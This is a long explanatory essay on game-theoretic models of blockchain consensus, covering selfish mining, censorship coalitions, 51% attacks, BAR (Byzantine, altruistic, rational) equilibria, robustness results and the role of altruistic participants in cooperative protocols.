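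They have not calculated how large I must be, but they find that it grows as the largest miner approaches half the mining power. Their model also leaves out network outages, which can cause forks even when no miner misbehaves. Waiting for a lead of I blocks would resolve these forks slowly, so they suggest settling one-block forks at random and expect the proof to carry over.

The theorem covers miners who deviate alone, with a pool counting as one miner. If two pools with 30% of the mining power each merge, they have 60% and the theorem no longer applies. When one miner has more than half the power, it ends up with practically all the blocks in every equilibrium.

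There is also a bad equilibrium when the largest miner has less than half of the mining power. If every miner builds only on its own blocks, the largest miner's chain eventually becomes and remains the longest, and no other miner can gain by changing strategy, because nobody would build on its blocks. Mueller-Frank and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since the other miners would leave and Bitcoin would probably lose its value. Still, because this equilibrium exists, proving that a good one exists does not establish that miners will reach it.

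### When everyone expects everyone else to attack

The analysis of selfish mining assumes that one pool deviates while everyone else follows the rules. Yeo and Zhang (2025), in *Rational Censorship Attack*, consider what happens if all participants are willing to deviate. In their attack, a group with enough power to run the blockchain ignores everyone else's messages and divides all the rewards among its members. Yeo and Zhang prove that joining the group is an equilibrium, and so is starting it, even if the participants communicate only through public messages.

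Suppose ten participants have equal power and each earns 10% of the rewards. One of them proposes a group of eight, and the other nine apply for the seven remaining places, which are assigned at random. Each member will earn 12.5%, and the two left out will earn nothing. An applicant has a 7/9 chance of a place, so its expected share is 9.7%. That is less than the original 10%, but a participant who refuses to apply gets nothing, because the attack will succeed without it. Only the proposer, whose place is certain, expects to gain. Yeo and Zhang call this a tragedy of the commons.

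The result depends on several assumptions:

- Block rewards are the participants' only income, and their shares of power do not change.
- No participant is so large that the system cannot run without it.
- Nobody can predict the order in which participants will respond.
- Everyone knows how many participants the group can exclude before outsiders notice. If it excludes fewer, the coin's price stays the same. If it excludes that many or more, the price falls by enough to wipe out any gain.

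I would question the last of these most, since the group has to recruit in public and still escape notice when it attacks.

There is also an equilibrium in which nobody joins. If the other eight potential recruits refuse, the attack fails and the ninth earns 10% whether or not it joins. The ninth then refuses too, under the usual convention that participants follow the protocol when they are indifferent. So even if everyone is rational, which outcome occurs depends on what participants expect of one another.

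### Why Bitcoin has kept working

Mueller-Frank and colleagues write that observers have seen little selfish mining on Bitcoin, although there is evidence of it on some smaller blockchains. A lack of large pools cannot fully explain this, because Eyal and Sirer noted in 2013 that some pools had more than a quarter of the mining power, and at times more than a third.

Some selfish mining may have escaped notice. The 2018 version of *Majority Is Not Enough* describes two signs of it: abandoned blocks, and blocks that appear in unusually quick succession. But the network discards abandoned blocks, so an observer may miss them, and the unusual timing is too rare to give quick proof.

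Altruistic miners are another possible explanation. If they have more than two thirds of the mining power, all the other miners together fall below the threshold for γ = 0. Eyal and Sirer doubted there were that many, since mining is open to anyone and attracts people by paying them. This was a conjecture, as they did not measure miners' motives.

Payoffs that the analysis omits could also make selfish mining unprofitable. In the example, the pool's share rises from 40% to 48.4%, so a fall of about 17% in the coin's price would cancel the gain. But the price will react only if people notice the attack or fear that one is under way. A miner who has bet against the coin would profit from the fall.

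Some attacks are harder to coordinate than others. An existing pool has a manager who can decide to hide blocks, though a spy among its members could reveal them. The censorship attack requires strangers to trust one another's statements about how much mining power they have. Yeo and Zhang think a few false statements could deter rational participants.

Badertscher, Garay and colleagues (2018), in *But Why Does It Work?*, give an explanation that does not rely on altruism, a majority of honest miners or a fear of falling prices. They use a method called rational protocol design, which treats security as a game between two players. A designer chooses the protocol, and then an attacker, who knows the protocol, chooses how a coalition of miners will behave. Leaving out some technical detail, the attacker's utility is

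u = b × c × E(B) − m × E(Q)

where b is the reward per block in coins, c is the coin's price, B is the number of blocks the coalition gets into the ledger, m is the cost of one attempt at the puzzle, and Q is the number of attempts. The designer's utility counts the other miners' income in the same way and subtracts a huge penalty if the ledger forks.

If every block pays the same, a coalition of any size does best by mining according to the rules, though it may make sure that the network delivers its blocks first. If mining is also profitable on average, the other miners have a reason to continue. With transaction fees, the result still holds if there are always enough high-fee transactions to fill blocks up to the maximum reward, but it can fail otherwise. For example, a majority coalition might fork the ledger to collect the same unusually large fees on both branches.

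This analysis assumes fixed difficulty and counts blocks, so it has the same limitation as Kiayias and Stouka's positive result. It explains why a pool would avoid selfish mining before the difficulty resets, but not why the pool would do so for years. It also assumes that miners do not profit from the payments recorded in the ledger, which excludes double spends.

Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, in *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks*, later found that this utility function wrongly implies that miners have no reason to carry out such attacks. Ethereum Classic, a smaller proof-of-work blockchain, suffered three in August 2020 by miners with a majority of the mining power. Adding a payoff for double spending does not solve the problem, because a block is worth the same however far in the future it comes, so an attacker can always do better by mining honestly for longer.

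They therefore made later rewards worth less. With figures estimated from Ethereum Classic, attacking is then the best strategy if the double spend is valuable enough. The new function also lets a designer calculate how many further blocks users should wait for before treating a payment as final. But they chose the function partly because it fits attacks that had already happened, so the fit is weak evidence that the function describes what miners want.

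An all-rational model can show how large an omitted cost would have to be to deter an attack, as with the 17% fall in price above. It cannot show whether miners hold back because of that cost or would follow the rules anyway, since both kinds of miner behave identically under current conditions. If betting against Bitcoin became cheap, for instance, a rational miner might start hiding blocks, while an altruistic one would not.

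The model also leaves out forks that nobody intended. In March 2013 a software bug split Bitcoin's ledger, and the two largest pools ended the split by manually abandoning one branch. They may have done this for Bitcoin's sake or to protect their own income, but no miner's utility function explains why the ledger split.

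## Adding Byzantine participants to the analysis

In *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina give an example of how one Byzantine participant can upset an equilibrium among rational ones. Employees connect to their firm's network through one of two servers. The slow server never fails and gives each user a payoff of 1. The fast server gives each user 2, but if too many connect, it becomes useless and they all get 0.

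Suppose there are ten employees and the fast server can handle four. If all ten are rational, four using the fast server and six using the slow one is a Nash equilibrium. Anyone who switched to the fast server would crash it and get 0 instead of 1, and anyone who left it would get 1 instead of 2.

Now suppose that one of the six employees on the slow server is Byzantine. It can switch to the fast server and crash it, which leaves the four users there with nothing. If the rational employees prepare for this, only three of them will use the fast server. The Byzantine employee can then join them without doing any damage, and a fourth rational employee stays away because the server would crash if the Byzantine employee joined too. But if the Byzantine employee stays on the slow server, one place on the fast server goes unused.

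### Three ways to allow for Byzantine behaviour

Consider a rational employee who could become the fourth user of the fast server. Its payoff depends on what the Byzantine employee does:

| | Byzantine employee on slow server | Byzantine employee on fast server |
|---|---|---|
| **Join the fast server** | 2 | 0 |
| **Stay on the slow server** | 1 | 1 |

Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, describe three ways to define the best response in such a situation:

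- **Prepare for the worst.** Joining could bring 0 and staying always brings 1, so the employee stays.
- **Assign probabilities.** If the Byzantine employee uses the fast server with probability p, joining is worth 2(1 − p) on average. The employee joins if p is less than 1/2.
- **Demand a choice that is best in every case.** There is none here, because joining is better in one column and staying is better in the other.

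The choice of rule changes the prediction. If everyone thinks p is 0.2, four rational employees will use the fast server and expect 1.6 each, but if everyone prepares for the worst, only three will use it. Under the strictest rule, the game has no equilibrium.

### Worst-case equilibrium

In a BAR Nash equilibrium, or BARNE, each rational participant chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff. Let s be the strategies of the rational and altruistic participants, and let τ be a joint strategy of the Byzantine ones. For every rational participant i and every alternative strategy s′, a BARNE requires

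min uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ, τ) ≥ min uᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ, τ)

where each minimum is over everything the Byzantine participants could do. The altruistic participants follow the protocol on both sides of the inequality. Only lone deviations count, so a BARNE may still be open to a coalition.

Reynouard and colleagues prove that a BARNE exists under three conditions:

- The set of strategies is compact and convex. Roughly, it has no missing edges, and any blend of two strategies is also a strategy.
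- Each rational participant's utility is continuous, so a tiny change in anyone's strategy cannot make it jump.
- Each rational participant's utility is concave in its own strategy, so a blend of two strategies pays at least the corresponding average of their payoffs.

Any game with finitely many participants and actions meets these conditions if participants can choose their actions at random. To prove the theorem, Reynouard and colleagues replace each rational participant's utility with its worst-case value. Taking the minimum preserves continuity and concavity, so the new game has a Nash equilibrium by a standard theorem. This equilibrium is a BARNE of the original game.

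If the game treats all participants alike, there is also a BARNE in which every rational participant uses the same strategy. This matters for blockchains because a designer usually gives everyone the same program. In the server example, the program could choose a server at random. With ten rational employees, each would choose the fast server about 39% of the time. If one of the ten is Byzantine, each of the other nine would choose it about 32% of the time. The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is the prescribed protocol, or that it is good for anyone.

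A BARNE also depends on how many participants of each type there are, which a blockchain designer rarely knows. Reynouard and colleagues therefore define two kinds of stability. A BARNE is locally stable if it remains an equilibrium under small changes in t and k. It is globally stable, up to chosen limits on t and k, if it remains an equilibrium for every combination within those limits.

Removing Byzantine participants can destroy an equilibrium. Suppose three rational employees use the fast server and t, the number of Byzantine employees, is one. If t rises to two, the equilibrium fails because the server may crash. It also fails if t falls to zero, because a fourth employee would then gain by joining. If six of the ten employees are Byzantine, all four rational ones use the slow server, and this remains an equilibrium as long as at least four employees are Byzantine. This equilibrium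 is locally but not globally stable.

The number of rational participants matters less when the strategy being tested is the protocol itself. If all the others follow the protocol, a participant's best response is the same whether the others do so out of obedience or self-interest. The analyst then only has to vary t, the number of Byzantine participants. Varying t alone can still rule out a protocol. In the standard voting protocol that Reynouard and colleagues study, checking blocks is an equilibrium for at most one value of t.

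### Equilibria that hold whatever the Byzantine participants do

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) used the strictest rule three years before the BAR model appeared. It considers a planner who sets the rules for a group decision among n players and knows only that at most t of them are faulty. In a fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, no non-faulty player can gain by deviating alone, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do. With t = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With t = n − 1, each player's strategy must be a best response to anything the others might do.

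Eliaz's faulty players may be making mistakes, trying to wreck the decision or pursuing unknown preferences, so they closely resemble Byzantine participants. Under the strict rule, the planner does not have to guess what the other players believe about the faulty ones. A less demanding rule would work only if the planner knew those beliefs.

Eliaz also pointed out that good incentives do not guarantee a good outcome. In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is a best response whatever the others do, so truthful bidding is a fault-tolerant equilibrium for any t. But a single faulty bidder can bid too much and win the item instead of the person who values it most. Similarly, even if every rational validator's best strategy is to follow the protocol, a blockchain's designer still has to prove that the Byzantine validators cannot fork the ledger.

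Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in an earlier paper also called *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, combined tolerance of unexpected behaviour with resistance to coalitions. The result is the (k,t)-robust equilibrium, in which k is the size of the largest coalition that the equilibrium can withstand. In the form that Wong and colleagues use, a set of strategies s is (k,t)-robust if it meets two conditions for every Byzantine group T of up to t participants and everything τ that the group might do:

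- **Immunity.** Nobody outside T ends up worse off than if everyone had followed s: uᵢ(s₋T, τ) ≥ uᵢ(s).
- **Resilience.** No coalition C of up to k other participants has a joint deviation σ that benefits all its members. That is, uᵢ(σ, s₋(C∪T), τ) > uᵢ(s₋T, τ) cannot hold for every i in C.

Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern give examples that distinguish the two conditions. In one game, everyone gets 1 if all play 0, but if exactly two players play 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. No single player gains by switching from 0 to 1, but a pair does, so the equilibrium in which all play 0 is not resilient to coalitions of two. In another game, everyone gets 2 if all stay to bargain, but if anyone goes home, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition can improve on 2, but one irrational player who goes home leaves everyone who stays with 0.

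Abraham, Dolev and colleagues use a stronger definition of resilience, in which no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits even one of its members. This covers a participant who pays other people to cooperate or has taken over their machines, both of which are realistic on a blockchain.

Much of the research on robustness asks when participants can replace a mediator, a trusted party who collects everyone's information and tells each of them what to do, by exchanging free messages among themselves. The lecture slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* list the thresholds for n participants, of whom up to t are Byzantine and up to k may form a coalition. If the designer does not know the participants' utilities, n must be greater than 3k + 3t. With 100 participants, ten of them Byzantine, this allows coalitions of up to 23. If the designer knows the utilities and the participants can punish anyone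 caught deviating, n need only be greater than 2k + 3t, which allows coalitions of up to 34.

Approximate robustness may be easier to achieve in large groups. *Fault tolerance in large games* bounds the damage Byzantine players can do in several classes of large game, including anonymous games, in which payoffs depend on how many players choose each action and not on who they are. The server example is an anonymous game. Suppose one Byzantine employee always uses the fast server, and everyone else chooses a server at random as if there were no Byzantine employee. With ten employees, the expected payoff from choosing the fast server falls from 1 to about 0.66. With 1,000 employees and a server that can handle 400, it falls only to about 0.97.

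This relies on random choices, which make it unlikely that one extra user will change the outcome. When participants act predictably, a single participant can change the outcome however many there are. If exactly 400 of the 1,000 employees were assigned to the fast server, one intruder would still crash it.

### Why costly messages rule out robustness

In 2011, Wong and colleagues proved that (k,t)-robust equilibria do not exist in a large class of systems. They call these systems communication games and make the following assumptions:

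- Sending a message costs something and brings the sender no immediate benefit.
- Participants benefit only if the system works, which requires some of them to communicate.
- The system can work even if up to t participants fail.
- A participant who has sent a message cannot prove it without the recipient's help.

The theorem is that no communication game has a (k,t)-robust equilibrium with k and t at least one, except for trivial equilibria in which nobody gains anything, such as one in which nobody sends any messages.

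The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there is a non-trivial robust equilibrium. Somebody has to send the first message, so let Alice be a participant who, with some probability α, sends a message to Bob before receiving any. Now suppose Bob is Byzantine and never sends anything.

Alice could follow the same strategy but leave out her messages to Bob. Nobody else would notice, because Bob tells nobody what he has received and Alice could not have proved that she sent anything. The system would work as before, and Alice would save at least α × γ, where γ is the cost of a message. She therefore gains by deviating if Bob is silent. A robust equilibrium allows no gain from deviating in any case, so it cannot exist.

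Wong and colleagues compare the strict rule to requiring that car insurance be the best choice whether or not a thief takes the car. The premium is wasted if the car is never stolen. People buy insurance anyway because they decide before they know whether it will be stolen.

Relaxing half of the requirement does not help much. If everyone knows who is Byzantine but not what they will do, rational participants must avoid sending messages to the Byzantine participants, who might be silent. But a Byzantine participant might also reward anyone who contacts it, and if the reward could exceed the cost of a message, avoiding contact is not always best. If everyone knows how the Byzantine participants will behave but not who they are, the proof still works when the Byzantine participants crash at the start. Wong and colleagues extend it to Byzantine participants who behave normally until a known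 time and then stop responding to what others do.

### When messages are free or nearly free

The theorem does not apply if messages cost nothing. Clement, Napper and colleagues prove in *A Theory of BAR Games* that a classic broadcast protocol by Dolev and Strong is (k,t)-robust in that case. Participants already get all the benefits they can from the protocol, and deviating would save them no costs, so they have no reason to deviate.

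Much of the later work on blockchains treats messages as free or nearly free. *CoBRA* (Avarikioti and colleagues) does so, and *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers* (Halaburda, He and Li, 2022) omits the costs of sending and checking messages. This is a reasonable approximation if a vote costs far less than the reward. If a protocol is robust when messages are free, then adding message costs lets a participant gain by deviating at most what it would have spent on messages by following the protocol. A validator who earns 10 coins and spends 0.01 on messages can therefore raise its net income by no more than about 0.1%.

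Such a protocol is an ε-Nash equilibrium with a small ε. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern consider this enough for many practical purposes, since modifying the program takes effort and may introduce bugs. They mention a video-streaming system in which deviating can raise a participant's utility by at most 10%. Its designers accepted this so that members could come and go.

The assumption that nobody can prove they sent a message may also not hold for a blockchain. Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues argue in *Committee-based Blockchains as Games Between Opportunistic players and Adversaries* that a protocol can reimburse the cost of voting because other participants can see the votes. But this works only for visible actions, and other participants cannot see whether a validator checked the block before voting. Checking can also cost much more than voting. Wong and colleagues note that their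 reasoning may extend to any action that costs something, so free votes do not make a protocol robust if it also requires expensive checking.

Even when messages are free, participants may not use them. The model of Halaburda and colleagues always has a "gridlock" equilibrium, in which participants ignore the messages they receive and never add anything to the ledger.

### Equilibria that depend on fear

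Wong and colleagues propose that analysts settle for equilibria that are best given what participants expect, even if the participants may regret their choices later. One option is a worst-case equilibrium, in which the worst case covers both who is Byzantine and what they do. The other is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each participant i assigns a probability μᵢ(T, τ) to every possible Byzantine group T and strategy τ. For a participant who deviates alone, the condition is

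Σ μᵢ(T, τ) × uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ, τ) ≥ Σ μᵢ(T, τ) × uᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ, τ)

where both sums are over all groups and strategies that i considers possible.

They show that both kinds exist in a repeated quorum game. Suppose there are ten participants, of whom up to two are Byzantine. In each round, everyone decides whether to send a message to each of the other nine. A participant gains b for receiving at least seven messages and loses γ for each message sent or received. The prescribed strategy is to send to everyone who has always sent to you, but to stop sending to anyone once more than two participants have ever failed to send to you.

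Now suppose Alice is certain that everyone else will always send their messages. She can stop sending to two of the others, who will stop sending to her in return. She still receives seven messages a round but handles 14 in total instead of 18, so deviating is profitable.

If Alice prepares for the worst, she will not risk stopping her messages to Bob. Two Byzantine participants might stop sending to him at the same moment. Bob would then have lost three senders, so he would stop sending to everyone. If the Byzantine participants did the same, the whole exchange would collapse, and Alice would lose all her future benefits to avoid sending a few messages.

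In this example, fear deters participants from deviating, as a fine would, so those who fear less need a larger benefit to follow the protocol. Suppose each round is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before, and pairs of participants may collude. If participants prepare for the worst, the strategy is an equilibrium when b is at least 23γ. If they instead expect each of two Byzantine participants to crash with a probability of 10% per round, the condition that Wong and colleagues give requires b to be about 18,000γ. They did not try to find the smallest sufficient benefit, so the true gap may be narrower. Even so, a designer who assumes that participants fear the worst may overestimate their willingness to follow the protocol.

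### The virus inoculation game

Fear can also leave participants better off as a group. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, analyse a game in which the participants are computers on a grid. Each can install antivirus software at a cost of 1 or go without. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads between unprotected neighbours. An infected computer loses L, so the expected cost of going without protection is

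L × c / n

where c is the number of computers in the same connected unprotected area. A selfish participant installs the software if c would be greater than n/L. It ignores the benefit to its neighbours, whom its software would also help to shield. The Byzantine participants claim to have installed the software but have not, so they can link areas that seem to be separate.

In a grid of ten columns with ten computers each and L = 10, one equilibrium has every second column protected. The 50 protected computers pay 1 each, and each of the others has an expected loss of 10 × 10/100 = 1, so the total is 100. If one computer in a protected column between two unprotected ones is secretly Byzantine, it connects those two columns into an unprotected area of 21 computers, and the expected total for the selfish participants rises to 121. With four Byzantine computers, one between each pair of neighbouring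 unprotected columns, that total rises to 316.

Now suppose everyone knows there is one Byzantine computer and prepares for it to be in the worst possible place. The old arrangement is no longer an equilibrium, because an unprotected computer could be in an area of 21. One new equilibrium adds a protected computer to each of the five exposed columns, alternately the fifth and the sixth from the top. These computers split the columns into areas of four and five, so no area has more than ten members even if the Byzantine computer links two of them.

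| | Software | Expected infection losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No Byzantine computer, and nobody fears one** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **One Byzantine computer that nobody suspects** | 49 | 72 | 121 |
| **One Byzantine computer that everyone fears** | 54 | 25.4 | 79.4 |
| **No Byzantine computer, but everyone fears one** | 55 | 20.5 | 75.5 |

In this example, the selfish participants do better with a Byzantine computer that they fear than with none, because five extra installations cost 5 and prevent much larger losses.

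Moscibroda and colleagues measure such effects with the price of malice, which is the total cost to the selfish participants in the worst equilibrium with t Byzantine participants, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium with none. If nobody suspects the Byzantine participants, the price grows roughly as 1 + t²/L while t is small. If everyone knows t and prepares for the worst, Moscibroda and colleagues prove only that the price is at least √π/48, or about 0.04. Fear therefore cannot reduce the cost of the worst equilibrium by more than a factor of about 27, and the bound does not show that it reduces the cost at all. The example above compares particular equilibria, which need not be the worst ones.

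Whether fear helps depends on who benefits from caution. In the virus game, selfish participants would otherwise buy too little protective software, and a frightened participant's purchase also protects its neighbours. In the server example, a frightened employee leaves a fast place empty, which helps nobody if the Byzantine employee does not use it.

Byzantine participants can also prevent an equilibrium from forming. If they keep announcing that they have installed or removed the software, selfish participants who believe them may keep changing their minds. Moscibroda and colleagues show that two Byzantine participants are always enough to keep this going forever, and that one is enough on some networks.

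### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

When every participant prepares for its own worst case, those worst cases may not all be possible together. In the virus example, the Byzantine computer cannot be next to all the others at once. Each of the 45 unprotected computers prepares for an expected loss of 1, or 45 in total, but their combined expected loss is only 25.4. Wong and colleagues also acknowledge that Byzantine failures are unlikely always to be the worst possible, so a participant willing to take risks will probably do better on average.

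Halaburda and colleagues defend the worst-case rule as a description of how people deal with ambiguity. A participant faces risk when it knows the probabilities, as with a lottery, and ambiguity when it does not. Economists have long studied people who are averse to ambiguity and judge each option by the least favourable assumption they consider possible. The rule seems plausible for attacks on a blockchain, since nobody has reliable statistics on what an unknown attacker will do.

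But their participants prepare for the worst in only some respects. In their game, the protocol picks a random leader, who proposes an addition to the ledger. The other participants exchange messages and then decide whether to accept it. A rational participant who refuses gets 0, while one who accepts earns R if all the other rational participants accept too and loses C if any of them refuse.

Suppose 20 of 100 participants are Byzantine, and rational leaders send their proposals to everyone. A participant who receives a proposal and sees nothing suspicious believes there is an 80% chance that the leader is rational. It assumes the worst of a Byzantine leader, which is that the leader would trick it into accepting alone. Its expected payoff from accepting is therefore 0.8R − 0.2C, so it accepts if R is at least a quarter of C. If it also applied the worst-case rule to the choice of leader,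 it would always expect to lose C and would never accept a proposal.

Clement, Napper and colleagues use a utility function that treats the number of Byzantine participants, their identities and their behaviour separately. For each of these, the analyst can either assume the worst case and take the minimum utility, or take an average weighted by probability. Operators may, for instance, have good records of how often machines crash but no basis for estimating how often a competitor will attempt sabotage.

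Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern warn that if rational participants rely on probabilities for Byzantine behaviour, their strategy may be "painfully far from a best response" when Byzantine participants do something the model leaves out. The worst-case rule guarantees a minimum payoff, provided that the limit on t holds and the other participants behave as assumed. But it is not always cautious for a designer to assume that participants use this rule. In the quorum game, Alice follows the protocol only because she assumes the worst case, so the designer should also check whether she would follow it if she did not.

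Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues instead model Byzantine participants as rational adversaries who want to disrupt the blockchain regardless of what it costs them, while "opportunistic" participants want to maximise their expected net rewards. Both groups choose best responses, and the analyst looks for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which participants also update their beliefs from what they observe. The adversaries then have a single plan, and everyone else responds to that plan instead of each participant assuming its own worst case. The analyst can also predict when an adversary will hold back, for example because an early attack would reveal its identity.

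The drawback is that the analyst has to know what the adversaries want. A broken machine has no goals, and a trader who has bet against the coin may prefer causing a scandal that lowers its price over halting the ledger. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues also assume that no messages get lost or delayed and that adversaries do not send conflicting messages to different participants. These assumptions exclude the attack that forked the four-validator ledger, in which a Byzantine validator signed two conflicting blocks.

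## Deciding whether to count on altruistic participants

An analyst who has allowed for Byzantine participants still has to decide whether to assume that any of the others are altruistic. Aiyer and colleagues designed their backup system as if none were. Other analysts rely on altruists. *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (2024), for example, includes them alongside rational participants who may profit from a fork and collude with Byzantine ones. A designer can also write a protocol that works without altruists but runs better with them.

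In *Reasoning with MAD Distributed Systems*, Alvisi and Wong conclude that when two participants deal with each other for the last time, rational ones will cooperate only if some altruists may be present. (MAD stands for "multiple administrative domains", which means the computers belong to different owners.) They write that earlier systems built on the BAR model neither depended on altruists nor made use of them. One worry was that altruists would encourage free-riding, because selfish participants could leave the work to them.

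### The last exchange

Rational participants often cooperate because they expect something in return later. A participant who is about to leave has no such reason to cooperate. If everyone can foresee that the last exchange will fail, they also have less reason to cooperate in the one before it. In *It's on Me! The Benefit of Altruism in BAR Environments*, Wong and Alvisi study this problem in peer-to-peer services such as file sharing.

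The usual remedies have been criticized as unrealistic. Some designers assume that participants will deal with each other forever, and others that participants ignore small gains. In a streaming system called BAR Gossip, participants who do not receive the data they expect pester the sender with repeated requests, which also burdens the participants doing the pestering. The threat works only if participants always blame the network for missing data and are willing to pester forever, as BAR Gossip's designers assume.

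Wong and Alvisi model the last exchange as a game between two players, here called the holder and the requester. The holder has data that the requester wants. In each round the holder either sends the data or does nothing, and then the requester either pesters or does nothing. The network loses each message with probability ρ, so silence may mean a refusal or a lost message. Their utilities are

holder: u = −s × (times it sends the data) − r × (requests it receives)

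requester: u = b − c × (requests it sends) − d × (copies it receives)

where the requester gets the benefit b only once, and only if the data arrives. Neither player knows the other's type. Each starts with a probability for every type and updates it after each round.

### Why nobody sends anything without altruists

Suppose every participant is rational or Byzantine. A rational requester will not pester if no data can follow, because the request would cost c and bring nothing. A rational holder will not send the data if no request can follow, because its only gain from sending is to avoid later requests. Byzantine participants do not change this reasoning, since Wong and Alvisi assume that rational participants do not expect to influence them.

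In a game with a fixed number of rounds, there is a last time at which a rational player might send the data or pester. That player would do better to do nothing at that point, so rational players never send or pester in equilibrium.

Removing the limit on rounds does not help if some Byzantine holders never send anything or some Byzantine requesters never stop pestering. Suppose 1% of requesters are Byzantine and pester forever, the rest stop once they have the data, and the network loses 5% of messages. If a holder has sent the data twice and still receives requests, there is an 80% chance that the requester is Byzantine. If the requests continue after a third attempt, the chance is about 99%. At some point sending again is no longer worthwhile, so the exchange has an end and the argument for a fixed number of rounds applies.

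### How a few altruists make pestering worthwhile

Wong and Alvisi next add altruists who follow a prescribed strategy. An altruistic holder sends the data in the first round. After that, it sends the data only when pestered, and only sometimes, so that each request brings the data with probability q. An altruistic requester pesters until the data arrives or the last round comes.

Let V be the value of the data to the requester minus the cost of receiving it, c the cost of a request, and q the probability that the request gets the data. Pestering a known altruist is worthwhile if c is at most qV. For example, if c is 1, V is 1,000 and q is 0.1, the requester spends 1 for an expected gain of 100.

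A requester who does not know the holder's type also has to consider how many requests it can still make. With m requests left, including the present one, it prefers to pester if it believes that the holder is altruistic with probability at least

c / [(1 − q)ᵐ⁻¹ × qV + (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ⁻¹) × c]

The requester in the example needs a belief of only 1% when it has one request left, but 7% when it has 20, because skipping one request does no harm if any of the other 19 would succeed. The table applies the condition to a requester with 20 requests left, each costing 1.

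| Chance that a request to an altruist brings the data | Belief needed if the data is worth 1,000 | Belief needed if the data is worth 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 7.0% | 0.07% |
| **20%** | 26% | 0.35% |
| **30%** | 75% | 2.8% |
| **50%** | 99.9% | 91% |

These are the beliefs the requester needs when it decides whether to pester, after the first round has failed. Suppose half of all participants are Byzantine and never send anything, 5% are altruistic, and the other 45% are rational and send the data once, in the first round. If nothing arrives, the requester concludes that the holder is probably Byzantine, because only one message in 20 gets lost. Its belief that the holder is altruistic falls from 5% to about 0.5%. With q at 10%, that is still enough to justify pestering for data worth 100,000, but far too little for data worth 1,000.

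Once rational requesters are willing to pester, rational holders have a reason to send the data. If a holder sends it when k requests are still to come from a requester who lacks it, the expected saving is (1 − ρ)² × k × r, where ρ is the fraction of messages lost and r is the effort of receiving a request. The factor (1 − ρ) is squared because both the data and the requests may get lost. Suppose sending the data takes twice as much effort as receiving a request and the network loses 5% of messages. The holder then gains from sending only if at least three requests are still to come. If exactly three remain, it sends the data only if it is at least 74% sure that the requester is not Byzantine and still lacks the data. Altruists thus affect the holder indirectly, by giving rational requesters a reason to carry out their threat to pester.

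### What the simulations found

Wong and Alvisi used simulations to estimate how many altruists are enough. For the requester, they set the network loss at 5%, the cost of a request at 1 and the net value of the data at 1,000 or 100,000. In most runs, they used 20 rounds and assumed that a tenth of the non-Byzantine participants were altruistic. To be cautious, they also assumed that rational holders would send the data only in the first round.

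They worked through every possible course of the game for the holder. Sending the data lowered the holder's utility twice as much as receiving a request did, the network lost 5% or 25% of messages, and Byzantine requesters pestered in each round with a probability of 10%, 50% or 100%. If the requester pestered throughout, a holder who began 85% sure that the requester was not Byzantine sent the data between 2 and 17 times. The holder sent it more often when the network was less reliable, because a repeated request was then more likely to mean that the data had been lost.

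They report that rational participants cooperate even when fewer than 10% of participants are altruistic, the network loses 5% of messages, and more than half of the remaining participants are Byzantine. As the example above suggests, cooperation under these conditions with 20 rounds requires the data to be worth far more than the cost of asking for it.

Altruists who are too generous do harm by discouraging rational requesters from pestering. If an altruistic holder responds to more than about one request in three, a rational requester will pester in every round only if it believes that nearly all non-Byzantine participants are altruistic. A generous altruist would soon respond, so a requester who has pestered a few times without success concludes that the holder is not altruistic and gives up. If altruists respond to two requests in three, requesters keep pestering only if the network loses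 more than 25% of messages. Longer games also discourage pestering, for a similar reason.

The requester acts on its beliefs about altruists, and those beliefs may be wrong. If the altruists left without anyone noticing, rational requesters would keep pestering and rational holders would keep sending. If many altruists were present but participants were too cynical to believe it, the pestering would stop. A designer who relies on this effect therefore has to know what participants believe about one another, as well as how many altruists there are.

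### Using altruists without depending on them

Martin (2007), in *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services*, proposes a kind of equilibrium for protocols that ask altruists to do more than rational participants would. The designer specifies the protocol, which altruists follow, and a set of acceptable variations on it, called the rational envelope. The two form a BAR equilibrium if no rational participant can do better by leaving the envelope. (Despite the name, this is a different concept from the BAR Nash equilibrium, or BARNE.) In symbols, for every participant i and every program s′ that it could run, there must be a program s″ in the envelope such that

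ûᵢ(s′) ≤ ûᵢ(s″)

where û is the participant's worst-case utility. The designer must also prove that the protocol works whichever variations the rational participants choose. If the envelope contains nothing but the protocol, this becomes the usual requirement that following the protocol is in every rational participant's interest.

Martin's example is ATRB+, a broadcast protocol. One participant sends a message, and all the other non-Byzantine participants have to accept the same one. A Byzantine sender might send different messages to different participants, so the recipients have to compare what they received. Martin reduces this extra work by routing it through f + 2 participants acting as relays. The model treats work as ten times as burdensome for a busy machine as for an idle one, so the protocol gives priority to relays that report being idle.

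Nobody can check participants' reports of whether they are busy. Altruists answer truthfully, while rational participants always say they are busy. The envelope permits this lie but does not let participants skip messages. If one does, the others shun it, and it then has to send them messages that use more resources than the ones it skipped.

Suppose six of ten participants have idle machines and four have busy ones. With f = 2 there are four relays, and a relay's work costs 1 on an idle machine and 10 on a busy one. If everyone is rational, they all claim to be busy and take turns as relays, at an average cost of 18.4 per broadcast. If five of the six participants with idle machines are altruistic, four of them are always available as relays, and the cost falls to 4. A Byzantine participant may claim to be idle to become a relay, but at least two of the four relays are not Byzantine.

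If there are no altruists, ATRB+ spreads the work evenly and still guarantees that every non-Byzantine participant accepts the same message. Martin and Alvisi (2007), in *How to Leverage Altruism*, say that protocols of this kind "degrade gracefully". A designer who overestimates the number of altruists loses some efficiency but does not risk a fork.

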